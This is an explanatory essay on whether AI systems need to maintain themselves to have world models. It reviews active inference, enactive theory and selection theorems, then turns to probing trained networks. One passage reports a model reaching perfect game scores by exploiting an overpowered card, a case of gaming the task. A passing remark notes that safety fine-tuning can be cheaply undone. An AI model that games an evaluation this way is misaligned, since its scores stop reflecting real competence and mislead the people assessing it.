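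Composer supports the forecast that developers would tighten the loop. But Cursor trains it on a reward, so it doesn't test the more interesting prediction that a model which minimises prediction error will begin to change the world to fit its predictions. Cursor also replaces each version within hours, however well it performs, so only the lineage could be said to persist.

Other systems are closer to proposals. Developers usually can't access the places where users run a model, and they receive text about what happened instead of a score. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* addresses this by extracting lessons from that text, training them into the weights and releasing the model again. *CLaaS* (2026) puts continual weight updates behind an ordinary chat interface, so that a model could improve while people use it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares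 learning through retained text with learning through weight updates, and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use retained experience.

There is also evidence that keeping a record of experience is not enough. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), leading models played the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times and showed no improvement. In October 2026, Epoch AI added that GPT-6 Astra had got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. A model can now do extremely well at the game, but a high score doesn't show that practice produced it.

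Even supporters of active inference disagree about whether this is enough. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes the closed loop a defining property of physical agents and contrasts them with "offline" AI. In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) argues that present AI systems cannot form and revise their own objectives, and that they rely on a hidden workforce of annotators, moderators and engineers. Wen proposes using a language model as the world model inside a larger agent that has its own preferences. The language model would then be only a component, and it isn't clear who other than an engineer would supply the agent's preferences.

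### What the generality of the principle buys

Even with the loop closed, the argument from generality doesn't show that a trained model has knowledge of subjects such as chess or chemistry. Suppose an engineer replaces the model's weights with random numbers and leaves the processor running. The processor keeps the same casing, connections and temperature range, so if the free energy principle applied to it before, it still does. Whatever the principle guarantees about the trained model must therefore also hold for the random one, which has no knowledge of chess or chemistry.

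One could draw the boundary around the model's text instead of the hardware, treating its inputs as senses and its outputs as actions, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. But the boundary across which a language model predicts is different from the one across which it receives what keeps it running. A power cut stops a running model without passing through its text input, and the text may give no warning of it. A fish, by contrast, can sense many of the things that could kill it.

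Kulveit partly shares the worry about generality. He tells Filan that trying to explain everything with the free energy principle may be too ambitious, though he would like to see something like a physics of intelligent systems. His own account also makes a claim that could have turned out false. If active inference is right, minimising prediction error should be enough for a system with enough capacity to form complex representations of the world. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without any model of the world, and cite evidence of world models emerging in trained networks.

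This seems a good reply to the charge that active inference predicts nothing about language models. But it doesn't support the argument from persistence, because the model's richness comes from the text and the training. A network could learn just as much even if its developers deleted it an hour after training ended.

### Prediction error and staying in existence

The mapping is persuasive partly because the same expression, −ln p, appears on both sides. For a language model, the loss on a single word is

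L = −ln p_w(next word | preceding words)

where p_w is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the word that actually comes next. If the network gave that word a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. This is the same as the surprise of the stranded fish in the earlier example, whose skin is dry only 1% of the time.

But the fish's 1% is how often a fish is found in that condition, while the network's 1% is the probability it assigned to a word. A fish that stays in that condition will die. An unexpected word does the network no such harm, since at most it changes the weights slightly during training.

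Supporters of active inference connect prediction to survival through "self-evidencing". *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) uses the term to mean that organisms seem to act as if they were maximising the evidence for their own model of the world. If a fish's model predicts that it will be in water, acting to confirm the model also keeps the fish alive. The connection depends on what the model predicts, because a fish whose model predicted that it would be dry would confirm the model by leaving the water.

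In the theory, "fixed priors" supply the right expectations. Evolution has fixed the brain's expectation of normal body temperature, so a person who gets cold can't remove the error by learning to expect the cold, and has to warm up. Kulveit says that without something like fixed priors, an active inference system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. He agrees with Filan that pretraining has no real equivalent of them.

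He suggests that later training partly fills the gap by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, which then lead to helpful text. Filan objects that anyone can undo safety fine-tuning on very large models for under a hundred dollars, which would be surprising if the fine-tuning had installed anything as fundamental as a fixed prior. Kulveit accepts that the mechanism is quite different in humans, whose fixed priors shape all their learning from the start. But even a fixed belief about being helpful would concern the text, and wouldn't give the model an expectation of being powered or stored that it then acted to fulfil.

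The lineage of models offers a more promising link. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post that set out many of the same ideas as *Predictive Minds*, describes a hypothetical case in which some computation inside a model produces an excellent explanation of a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation, and it spreads to papers and blogs. If the next model has or develops the same computation, training will strengthen it because the computation now predicts the training text better. The post emphasises that none of this requires the model to want anything.

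In this case, something does help to bring about its own continuation, through prediction error. But it is only one computation among many, and the lineage as a whole doesn't depend on the process. If every output of the old model vanished from the internet, a company could still train a successor on text that people had written. The self-maintenance premise would therefore fail for the lineage, even with the loop closed. Kulveit later suggested, in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, that some drive to persist may come with having goals. That would give an agent a reason to act for its own continuation, but it is a conjecture about agents with goals and doesn't follow from their having persisted so far.

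### Organisms depend on others too

Dependence on people can't by itself disqualify a language model. Wen's hidden workforce suggests an argument for excluding AI, that it doesn't keep itself going because people keep it going, but organisms depend on others too, and not only for amino acids. Human infants would die within days if nobody fed them, and some adults depend on pacemakers that other people designed, fitted and will have to replace.

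That seems right, but the reply only removes an objection. Someone who wants to include AI systems must still identify what a system's own activity contributes to keeping it in existence. Parents can feed an infant milk, but the infant's own cells use it to make new tissue and pump ions across their membranes. Nothing in a language model does comparable work to maintain its weights or processors.

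A defender could argue that a chatbot helps maintain itself by being useful. Good answers attract customers, whose payments keep it running, much as a farmer feeds a cow because it gives milk. This does contribute to its upkeep, since a model that stopped answering would probably not last long as a product. However, the cow also digests the feed and heals its own wounds, while technicians do all such work for the model. To find one system that both earns its upkeep and carries it out, the defender would have to include the data centre and the company that runs it.

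## The view that AI lacks what makes living things model their world

Writers in the enactive tradition see a fundamental difference between a cow and a model that technicians maintain. On their account, food and danger mean something to an animal because it has to keep rebuilding itself, whereas a system that people maintain has nothing comparable at stake. The claim that language models know little about the world is a separate one, and it isn't obvious that one claim supports the other.

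### From staying alive to having a point of view

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) set out the enactive argument for designers of artificial agents. It starts from a network of processes in which each process helps to keep at least one other going and depends on at least one other, as a cell's membrane and metabolism do. Enactive writers call such a network "operationally closed", although a cell still takes in food and gets rid of waste. The network is also precarious, because each process would run down without the others. Kiverstein and colleagues call a system with both properties autonomous. A crystal growing in a solution takes on a definite shape and keeps it, but it isn't autonomous, because it doesn't have to go on producing anything to remain a crystal.

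Autonomy alone doesn't make anything matter to a system, because it is all or nothing. A cell either keeps producing itself or dies, so a cell that was merely autonomous could drift towards death without responding. The argument therefore adds adaptivity, which the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo defined as a system's capacity to distinguish whether it is heading towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and to reverse direction when it is heading towards them. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before its reserves run out is adaptive in this sense.

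Kiverstein and colleagues derive norms from these two properties. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what each does to the processes that make up the bacterium. No observer has to set that standard, whereas a thermostat's target of 20 °C is right only because someone chose it. Since the bacterium acts on the difference between good and bad conditions, some places are better than others from its own point of view. Enactive writers call this "sense-making" and think meaning begins with it.

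The argument is also meant to solve AI's old relevance problem. A system that stores many facts has to find the few that bear on its present situation without checking them all. Kiverstein and colleagues think that organisms avoid the problem because their needs already structure what they perceive. This is plausible for a bacterium, which has few needs and few options, but it is much less clear how a need for food could help someone decide which clause of a contract to worry about.

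Enactive writers respond by extending autonomy from metabolism to behaviour. A habit can sustain itself because practising it strengthens it, and a person's network of habits can give rise to norms beyond biological survival. With this extension, the argument counts less against AI, because a robot might develop self-sustaining habits without a metabolism. Some researchers have pursued this approach because machines that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build.

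The relevance problem also may not separate organisms from AI in the way the argument requires. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that no framework in cognitive science has solved this problem. If nobody can yet explain how people pick out what is relevant, it is risky to infer that a language model can't do so because it has no body to maintain.

### Meaning without internal models

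Many enactive theorists reject talk of internal models altogether. They see perceiving as a skilled activity that doesn't require a perceiver to build and consult a picture of the world inside its head. They would therefore deny that any self-maintaining system, even an organism, must model its world. Their conclusion concerns meaning much more than representation. Kiverstein and colleagues are more willing than most to use models, but they still separate representation from meaning. They define information as a statistical correlation between the states of two systems, and argue that correlation alone doesn't make a state meaningful for the system that has it. A language model could carry any amount of information in this sense without meeting the enactive conditions for meaning.

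Nave (2022) makes a stricter version of the argument in *Every body's gotta eat*. Like van Es and Kirchhoff, Nave objects that the free energy principle fits inanimate things as well as organisms, but also finds the usual enactive definition of autonomy inadequate and replaces it with "closure among constraints", an idea from theoretical biology. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of energy or matter, as a membrane channels ions. There is closure when the flows help to rebuild the structures that channel them. A processor's circuits channel electric current, but the current wears them out over time instead of rebuilding them. For Nave, a system has its own existence as a goal only if it must keep finding energy to rebuild its constraints, which would otherwise fall apart for good.

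Nave also argues that no fixed set of equations can describe an organism in advance, because organisms depend on replacing their material and changing what they can do. Di Paolo and others make a related objection to the free energy principle. A system in a steady state eventually loses all trace of its history, whereas a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, or a person who learns a skill, acquires possibilities that didn't exist before. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system can minimise free energy while moving between temporary patterns without settling into any of them. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

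*The Problem of Meaning* aims to keep both theories. Two pendulum clocks that fall into step can be described as inferring each other's states, but neither can change its relation to the other. In work the paper describes, a simulated bacterium learned to swim towards food by choosing actions that it expected to lower its free energy in future. Even so, the paper's conclusion raises the objection that a model of autonomy may not itself be autonomous. The computer running the simulation, for example, would keep running if the bacterium never found any food.

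### Which conditions of agency language models fail

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the enactive argument to language models such as those behind ChatGPT, using three conditions for being an agent: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Language models don't meet this condition because people build and maintain them. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say which part of the system would be the individual, and they note that the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing, even when it is processing nothing.

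Normativity requires that a system be at risk unless it acts in certain ways, and that it be sensitive to this risk. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model, whose loss function comes from outside, meets neither condition. They also point out that a chatbot can often identify its mistakes when a user asks, but doesn't otherwise. This evidence is out of date, since coding agents now routinely find and correct their own errors without being asked.

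The argument about the source of the norms is stronger, but it has to account for the fact that a bacterium didn't choose its norms either, since evolution shaped its metabolism. An enactive theorist can reply that evolution explains how the bacterium came to need sugar, but sugar is good for the bacterium now because it would die without it. After training, a language model's loss function plays no comparable role in keeping the model in existence.

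Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example, a nurse's care serves a hospital patient's needs, but the patient isn't acting. Language models fail this condition only partly. They produce nothing until prompted, but each word they produce changes their next input, and software that gives them memory and tools lets them direct more of what follows. They will probably come closer to meeting the condition as agents work for longer without instructions. Working for longer won't help them meet the individuality condition in the same way, because an agent can work alone for a week without rebuilding any part of itself.

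Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is a "library-that-talks" and lacks autonomous agency. But they accept that language models are hard to exclude under theories that define the mind by representation and inference. On those theories, a language model's internal states approximate the world reasonably well, because the text it learned from reflects so much of the world. One can therefore consistently deny that a language model is an agent and accept that it has a world model.

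### Versions that keep internal models

Some writers who connect mind closely with life don't reject the idea that organisms model their world. *A tale of two densities* takes the middle position that an organism has a model of its world, but one that never exists apart from the organism's own activity. *Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Parr, Friston, the philosopher Andy Clark and others, is closer to the ordinary way of talking about models. It describes both brains and generative AI systems as having models that generate predictions.

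Proponents of this view think organisms and AI differ in what their predictions are for. An organism uses its model to control the actions that keep it alive, so the model must predict how those actions will change what the organism senses. Each action also tests the model. A bird that misjudges the distance to a branch finds out when it tries to land. A network trained on text predicts a record of what people did and noticed, and doesn't intervene in the events the text describes. Pezzulo and colleagues call this kind of AI "passive" and argue that intervening in the world is essential to developing genuine understanding.

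*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the brain circuits involved. Part of the brain predicts what the body will need and prepares for it, for example by prompting an animal to look for shelter before it gets dangerously cold. This gives the animal its own signals of success and failure, whereas engineers usually add goals to an AI system later. Other circuits help to separate the effects of the animal's own actions from everything else. When the animal moves, its sensory areas receive a copy of the motor command and cancel the sensations the movement should produce. Any sensations that remain probably come from outside.

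The same article describes a possible counterexample to the claim that survival requires a rich world model. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. In a worm that could not move, recordings from 109 of them still showed distinct patterns of activity associated with crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a largely built-in model of the worm's own movements, which need not represent much of its surroundings. The worm can starve or be poisoned, but it seems to survive with a very limited model of the outside world.

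Another version of this view comes from the debate about artificial consciousness. It rests on an "existential condition", which requires a system to sustain its existence partly through the computations it performs. If the free energy principle is right, organisms meet this condition, because the physical processes that keep an organism alive can also be described as inferences about its surroundings, so it couldn't stop making the inferences and stay alive. An ordinary computer could simulate the same inferences and still fail the condition, because its memory chips would continue to exist whatever they computed. Simulating an animal that must find virtual food wouldn't change this, since the computer survives whether or not the animal does.

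This argument concerns only what might separate a conscious organism from a computer that merely simulates one. It doesn't imply that the right computations are enough to keep a system alive, or that only living things could meet the condition. It also doesn't establish that a conscious machine would have to meet the condition, since it may be too strong. A requirement about causal structure is arguably a better candidate. In an ordinary computer, items in memory affect one another only through the processor, while neighbouring parts of an organism interact directly. A computer with a different design might meet that requirement without maintaining itself.

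The argument's main limitation for world models is its starting assumption that the computer performs the same computations as the organism. It concerns what else the computer might lack, so it can't show that the computer's model of the world is any less accurate.

### Stakes and accuracy

The enactive argument has the same problem. A system has stakes if events can go well or badly for it, and it has an accurate world model if the information in that model is correct. A weather-forecasting program has a good model of hurricanes but nothing at stake, and it will predict a hurricane's path equally well if the hurricane is about to flood the building that houses the program. Conversely, the roundworm *C. elegans* has a great deal at stake but probably no model of hurricanes. So even a conclusive argument that AI systems have no stakes would not settle how accurate their world models are.

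An enactive theorist could answer that the forecast means nothing to the program. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, the information that computers process means something only to the people who use them. This may well be right about meaning, but people can still compare the forecast with the hurricane, and a program with better physics will usually match it more closely, whoever the forecast is for.

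Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability test separates the accuracy of information from its value to a system, because it counts only information that helps that particular system persist. A program's knowledge of hurricanes may not help the computer it runs on persist but may greatly help a coastal town, even though the knowledge is equally accurate in both cases.

### What an untested model should get wrong

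A better reply is that a system that never tests its model by acting will have a less accurate model. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) suggests several ways in which passive training could limit a system. This version of the argument is much more useful because it can be tested.

One likely weakness is in separating causes from correlations. Suppose air pressure is low on half of all days, storms follow on 80% of those days and 10% of the others, and a barometer always shows the pressure correctly. In a record of readings and storms, 80% of low readings come before a storm. The record alone can't show whether the needle causes storms or whether low pressure causes both the low readings and the storms. Someone who pushes the needle down on randomly chosen days will find that storms follow only 45% of the time, which is how often they occur overall. An agent that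 can act therefore has a way to settle the question that isn't available to a reader of the record.

However, a language model learns from more than bare records. Its training text includes textbooks, which explain that barometers don't cause storms, and reports of many experiments. It can learn from other people's interventions without making any of its own. The predicted weakness should therefore be clearest where nobody has done the relevant experiment or written about it.

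Pezzulo and colleagues also suggest that learning only from human data may impose a ceiling, because the learner is confined to what humans know and express. This is not certain, since a collection of texts can imply things that none of their writers noticed. The suggestion also applies only to systems that learn from human data alone. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves have far surpassed the best human players, and developers now train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers can be checked. If such a language model goes beyond human knowledge, that would fit the idea that acting and seeing the result improves a system's model of the world.

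For robots, the expected failures are more physical. Joints wear, surfaces vary in friction, and motors respond after a delay. Pezzulo and colleagues think a system trained without exposure to these conditions may adapt poorly to noisy and ambiguous places, and that people may end up redesigning homes, factories and roads to suit the machines.

The brain circuits in the 2026 article suggest two more predictions. A system without a way to discount the effects of its own actions should sometimes mistake them for independent events. For example, a chatbot might persuade a user of something and then treat the user's agreement as new evidence that it was right. A system that doesn't track its own uncertainty should also be overconfident where it knows little, and do little to find out more.

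The writers who make this case are cautious. In their 2025 article, Pezzulo and colleagues allow that agency may be unnecessary if the training data are large and varied enough to contain every relevant contingency. In the 2026 article, they add that active and passive learning may produce similar representations of some subjects, such as space. They also say that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution.

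Even if all the predictions are correct, they concern learning by acting, which is different from self-maintenance. A chess program that plays against itself tests its moves thousands of times a second, but its survival doesn't depend on winning. A robot could learn about friction by dropping cups all day while its owner charged its battery and replaced its worn joints. To find out whether self-maintenance adds anything, researchers would have to compare two robots that both learn by acting, only one of which has to keep itself running. The case against passive training doesn't imply that the self-maintaining robot would model cups more accurately.

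An AI system that others maintain would probably learn about different things than one that maintains itself. A robot that has to find its own power has a reason to learn where the sockets are, but a robot whose owner charges it every night does not. That would leave a gap in the second robot's model, but it wouldn't make the robot wrong about anything else.

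## The view that training supplies the pressure instead

A robot whose owner charges it every night may still have to learn how cups behave if engineers adjust its controller each time it breaks one. People who stress this point accept that the self-maintenance premise fails for AI systems, but they don't think this matters, because they hold that a system that does well on sufficiently varied tasks must have a world model whether or not it maintains itself.

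### Selection theorems

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* gave this approach its name. A selection theorem is a result about the internal structure a system will have if some process selects it for doing well in a broad class of environments. The proof only has to show that any system without the structure does worse than some system with it. Natural selection, gradient descent and competition between firms should then all tend to favour the structure, because they all favour whatever performs better.

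A reviewer of Wentworth's post compares selection theorems to a limit on sorting. Three items can stand in six orders, and two yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish only four cases, so any method that sorts by comparing pairs will sometimes need a third comparison, no matter who programs it or what machine runs it. A selection theorem would similarly show that a task requires a certain structure, regardless of what the system is made of or what keeps it running.

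Wentworth also mentions that organisms fixed in one place don't usually develop brains, a biological pattern that might become a theorem. These organisms maintain themselves just as mobile animals do, so self-maintenance can't explain the difference. Animals that move about presumably face harder problems.

Wentworth listed Conant and Ashby's theorem among existing examples, all of which he thought had gaps. More recent theorems come much closer to showing that competence requires a world model.

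### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities completely describe how the environment behaves, so a world model here is an approximate list of them. The agent can see which state it is in and receives a goal. The proof does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

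The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair in several steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

Regret is the shortfall from the best possible performance. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal of depth up to n,

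P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the largest shortfall allowed. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 60% of the time.

Choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. It is offered two goals, and its first action commits it to one of them. One goal is for the door to open at most r times in the next ten pushes, and the other is for it to open more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the likelier outcome. A perfect robot will choose "more than r" for every r up to 6, and "at most r" from 7 onwards. An observer who knows only where the robot switches can work out that the door opens roughly 64% to 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the range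 narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. The theorem limits the error of the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For δ = 0.1, goals of depth up to 101 and P = 0.7, the error is at most 0.07. As long as δ is below 1, this limit shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it has some success at very long tasks. But an agent can satisfy the theorem and still be ignorant of rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the same agent's error can be nearly five times that probability.

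The result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be achieved by their next action. Such an agent needs to know which of two doors is likelier to open, but not whether the chances are 70% and 60% or 7% and 6%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a short-sighted agent, even a perfect one, place no limits on any individual probability.

They also tried the recovery method on agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

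### Competence on average

That experiment suggests that competence at every goal is a stronger assumption than necessary. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that low average regret is enough, even for agents that sometimes choose at random, by turning goals into bets.

Suppose one bet succeeds with probability u and the opposite bet with probability 1 − u. The margin m is the distance of u from ½, so the better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m. An agent that chooses the wrong bet with probability w lowers its chance of success by 2mw. As a fraction of the best chance, the loss is

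regret = 2mw / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the bets succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.03 can therefore put at most 4% of its choices on the wrong bet, so it must somehow register which outcome is more likely. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the same regret would allow it to choose wrongly more than three-quarters of the time. We can learn almost nothing about an agent from bets that are close to coin flips, because mistakes on them barely raise its regret.

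This extends to averages over many bets. Suppose an agent has an average regret of 0.03 across a large set of bets, half of which have margins of at least 0.3. The agent may do badly on a few of them, but on average it can choose wrongly in at most 8% of the bets with large margins. Nayebi uses this reasoning to recover approximate transition probabilities, as Richens and colleagues do, but without requiring a minimum performance on every goal.

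If taking an action in the model corresponds to intervening in the world, the recovered probabilities describe what would happen if someone intervened, so they count as a world model in the sense used here, which includes the effects of actions. But they don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, a doctor may know that each of two drugs cures 60% of patients without knowing whether a patient who died on one would have survived on the other.

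### When part of the world is hidden

Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment, so Nayebi also considers bets about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Low average regret again means that the agent mostly bets correctly when the margin is large, which can require memory.

For example, suppose a robot turns either left or right and then arrives at one of two identical-looking doors. The left door opens 80% of the time and the right one 20%. If the robot's memory doesn't record which way it turned, it must bet the same way at both. Always betting that the door will open gives a regret of 0 at the left door and 0.75 at the right one, an average of 0.375. Betting at random gives the same average. A robot with lower average regret must therefore remember something about its route.

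Bets of this kind don't generally reveal the agent's probability estimates, since an agent will make the same bet whether it thinks the chance of success is 60% or 90%. Nayebi solves this by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering each of a series of lotteries with known odds. If it prefers the event to a lottery that pays out 65% of the time, but not to one that pays out 75% of the time, its estimate probably lies between the two.

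Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to hidden states in a different way. The goals still refer to the real states, even if they all look the same to the agent. Oddly, after its first choice, an agent can do as well as possible at these goals by moving at random, and it may achieve one without knowing it. It only needs to judge which outcome is more likely under random movement. Cifuentes notes that moving at random might no longer work if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could achieve them perfectly without knowing the true probabilities. Nayebi's version seems more useful here because it requires only the distinctions that the agent can observe.

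### Predicting the next word

A simpler argument applies to the training of language models. The average loss on text has two parts:

average loss = H + KL

H is the uncertainty about the next word that remains even for someone who knows how likely each word is after the preceding text. KL is the divergence between those true probabilities and the network's. Training can't change H, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the network's probabilities closer to the true ones.

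Suppose that in half of a set of stories Ana puts her keys in a drawer, and in the other half she puts them in a pocket. Many pages later, each story says that Ana reached into the place where she had left them. In the drawer stories the next word is "drawer" 90% of the time and "pocket" 10% of the time, and in the pocket stories these percentages are reversed. A network that doesn't track where the keys are can do no better than give each word 50%, for a loss of 0.69, while one that does can reduce the loss to 0.33. Low loss therefore requires the network to track where the keys are, and the same applies to the rules of a game, the symptoms of a disease or anything else that affects which words come next.

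A network could in principle memorise the right continuation of every text instead. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* explains why this stops working in a varied environment. A look-up table succeeds only in situations it already contains. Copying the response to a similar-looking situation helps somewhat, but fails when situations that look alike call for different responses. Memory and training data are limited, so when most new situations differ too much from the stored ones, a system does better by working out what situation it is in. The post applies this argument to both evolution and gradient descent.

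Ruffini connects the same kind of loss with data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text, and the average loss determines how much space the stored text takes up. When the description of the model also counts towards the total, capturing a regularity reduces the total only if it saves more space than its description takes up. A network has limited room in its weights, so we should expect it to learn common regularities sooner than rare ones.

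The theorem's result that short-sighted agents need no world model does not automatically extend to a network trained on one word at a time. Those agents only choose between actions, so they only have to determine which is more likely to succeed. The loss on text, by contrast, depends on the probabilities themselves. A network that assigns 60% to a word that comes next 90% of the time has a higher loss than one that assigns 90%, even though both rank that word as the most likely. In this respect, next-word prediction is more like Nayebi's lotteries.

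Still, the argument concerns the world only as far as the world affects text. On this argument, training pushes the network to distinguish causes from correlations only where the distinction changes what people write.

### Survival as one task among others

None of these premises is about survival. The proofs hold whether failure would kill the agent or have no consequences. The theorem of Richens and colleagues even excludes permanent death, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Nayebi makes the same assumption for fully visible environments.

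Richens and colleagues mention death only as one possible reason for competence. An animal that could die if it fails has to succeed at its first attempt. The danger explains why the animal must perform well, and performing well requires a model. An engineer who trains a robot to succeed at its first attempt creates the same need for a model without putting the robot in danger.

Survival can itself be written as a task. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework in which an organism's reward comes from bringing internal quantities, such as temperature, closer to their best values. In its simplest form,

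reward = distance from the best value before the action − distance after it

A cold animal that moves into the sun receives a reward as it warms up, so the learning methods used for other tasks apply too.

Robot designers already combine survival with other goals. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move by drawing on human motion, gives the robot a small constant reward for every step before a training episode ends. It adds this "survival" reward to a reward for following commands and a term that regularises the robot's behaviour. An engineer decides how much survival counts towards the total.

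The amount of information an agent needs may not depend on which goal it has. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward there. The observer starts with no idea which environment it is. With n states and m available actions, the answer is

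n · log₂ m bits

for any reward that isn't the same in every state. If there are ten states and four actions, the policy carries 20 bits of information, whether the reward is for staying fed or for delivering parcels. In almost every environment, each state has a single best action, and it takes two bits to pick one action out of four.

This result applies only to an agent that is perfect, sees everything, has no memory and never chooses at random. It also excludes a state of permanent death, where no action makes any difference. Even when the result applies, 20 bits are far from a complete world model. In their informal explainer, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, Harwood and colleagues describe a mouse that always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Anyone who knows that the mouse always finds cheese can infer which boxes contain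 it, but not how the cheese got there.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) traces an organism's reward to its need to keep its essential variables within viable limits, whereas an engineer chooses a robot's reward. But the theorems take the goal and the level of success as given, so the source of the goal doesn't affect how much a system must know to achieve it.

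Nayebi's results also suggest that AI systems could develop something similar to biological drives. If a robot's tasks alternate between two regimes that call for different responses to the same observation, low regret requires an internal variable that tracks the current regime. Nayebi compares such variables to the internal states that regulate an animal's behaviour across many tasks, such as those studied in emotion research. A delivery robot might need one to track whether speed or careful handling matters more that day, even though neither affects its survival. Enactive writers could reasonably deny that the robot cares about either, but it would still have the functional structure of a drive.

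If a system's tasks determine how rich its model must be, survival need not require the richest model. A network that predicts text about chess, medicine and the weather faces far more varied demands than the worm *C. elegans* does in staying alive, so on this view the network should need the richer model.

### What the tasks leave out

The same reasoning limits what the theorems can establish. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, predicting text may require a language model to represent how data centres are cooled, but not whether the cooling in its own building is about to fail.

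In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents that can carry out instructions such as picking up a red block must have a partial world model of this kind, which covers the actions the instructions involve. Partial knowledge can also be an advantage. In table-top robotics tasks, planning with a language model restricted to relevant actions earned higher rewards than planning with it as a full world model.

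The theorems also assume competence without explaining where it comes from. They don't apply to a network with random weights, which performs badly, and they don't guarantee that training will improve it. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) addresses part of this gap. It notes that only reward shapes behaviour in standard reinforcement learning, and proposes that motivation to explore helps agents build models useful for later tasks. This hypothesis concerns how competence develops, whereas the theorems describe what a competent agent must have.

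It also isn't clear how well the competence described in the theorems matches that of real AI systems. Harwood and colleagues regard the goals used by Richens and colleagues as unnatural, because few people need an agent to bet on how often a door will open in the next hundred pushes. Richens and colleagues reply in effect that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably do. This is plausible, but writing good software doesn't establish that a model would meet the regret bound for any of these sets, so someone would have to test it.

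Recovering a world model from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains the information. An observer could use the same method to recover the transition probabilities from an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history, although the table never predicts anything.

No real system could store such a table for deep goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so even the number of digits in that number grows exponentially. A system of realistic size that did well on most of these goals would have to generate its answers from something much more compact. A reusable model of the environment is an obvious candidate, but the theorems don't show that it is the only one. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find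 out what it contains.

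## What trained models represent although they maintain nothing

Networks that predict moves in a board game or turns in a taxi ride make good test cases, because researchers know exactly what world produced the training records. The networks never act on that world while they learn, and nothing they do keeps them in existence. If they contain accurate world models, a system can have such a model without maintaining itself.

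The mistakes trained models make bear on the remaining disagreement. If passive learning is the problem, mistakes should appear where getting things right depends on having acted, whereas if training supplies the pressure to model, they should appear where training never tested the network. These cases often overlap, so only some results can help us decide between the two explanations.

### Reading a network and changing it

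A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact about the world from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If the probe is much more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one, training probably put that information there. But a powerful probe may compute the fact itself, and the network may never use the information its activations contain.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment in which a bird overhears a game of Othello and begins to call out legal moves. The players then find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that shows the exact state of their game. They could check whether the bird relies on the grid by moving a seed and listening for a change in its next call. Researchers run the same kind of test on networks by altering the activations and seeing whether the output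 changes.

A third method uses only the model's outputs and tests whether they are consistent with a single world. It requires no assumptions about how the network stores information, but it can't show why the outputs go wrong.

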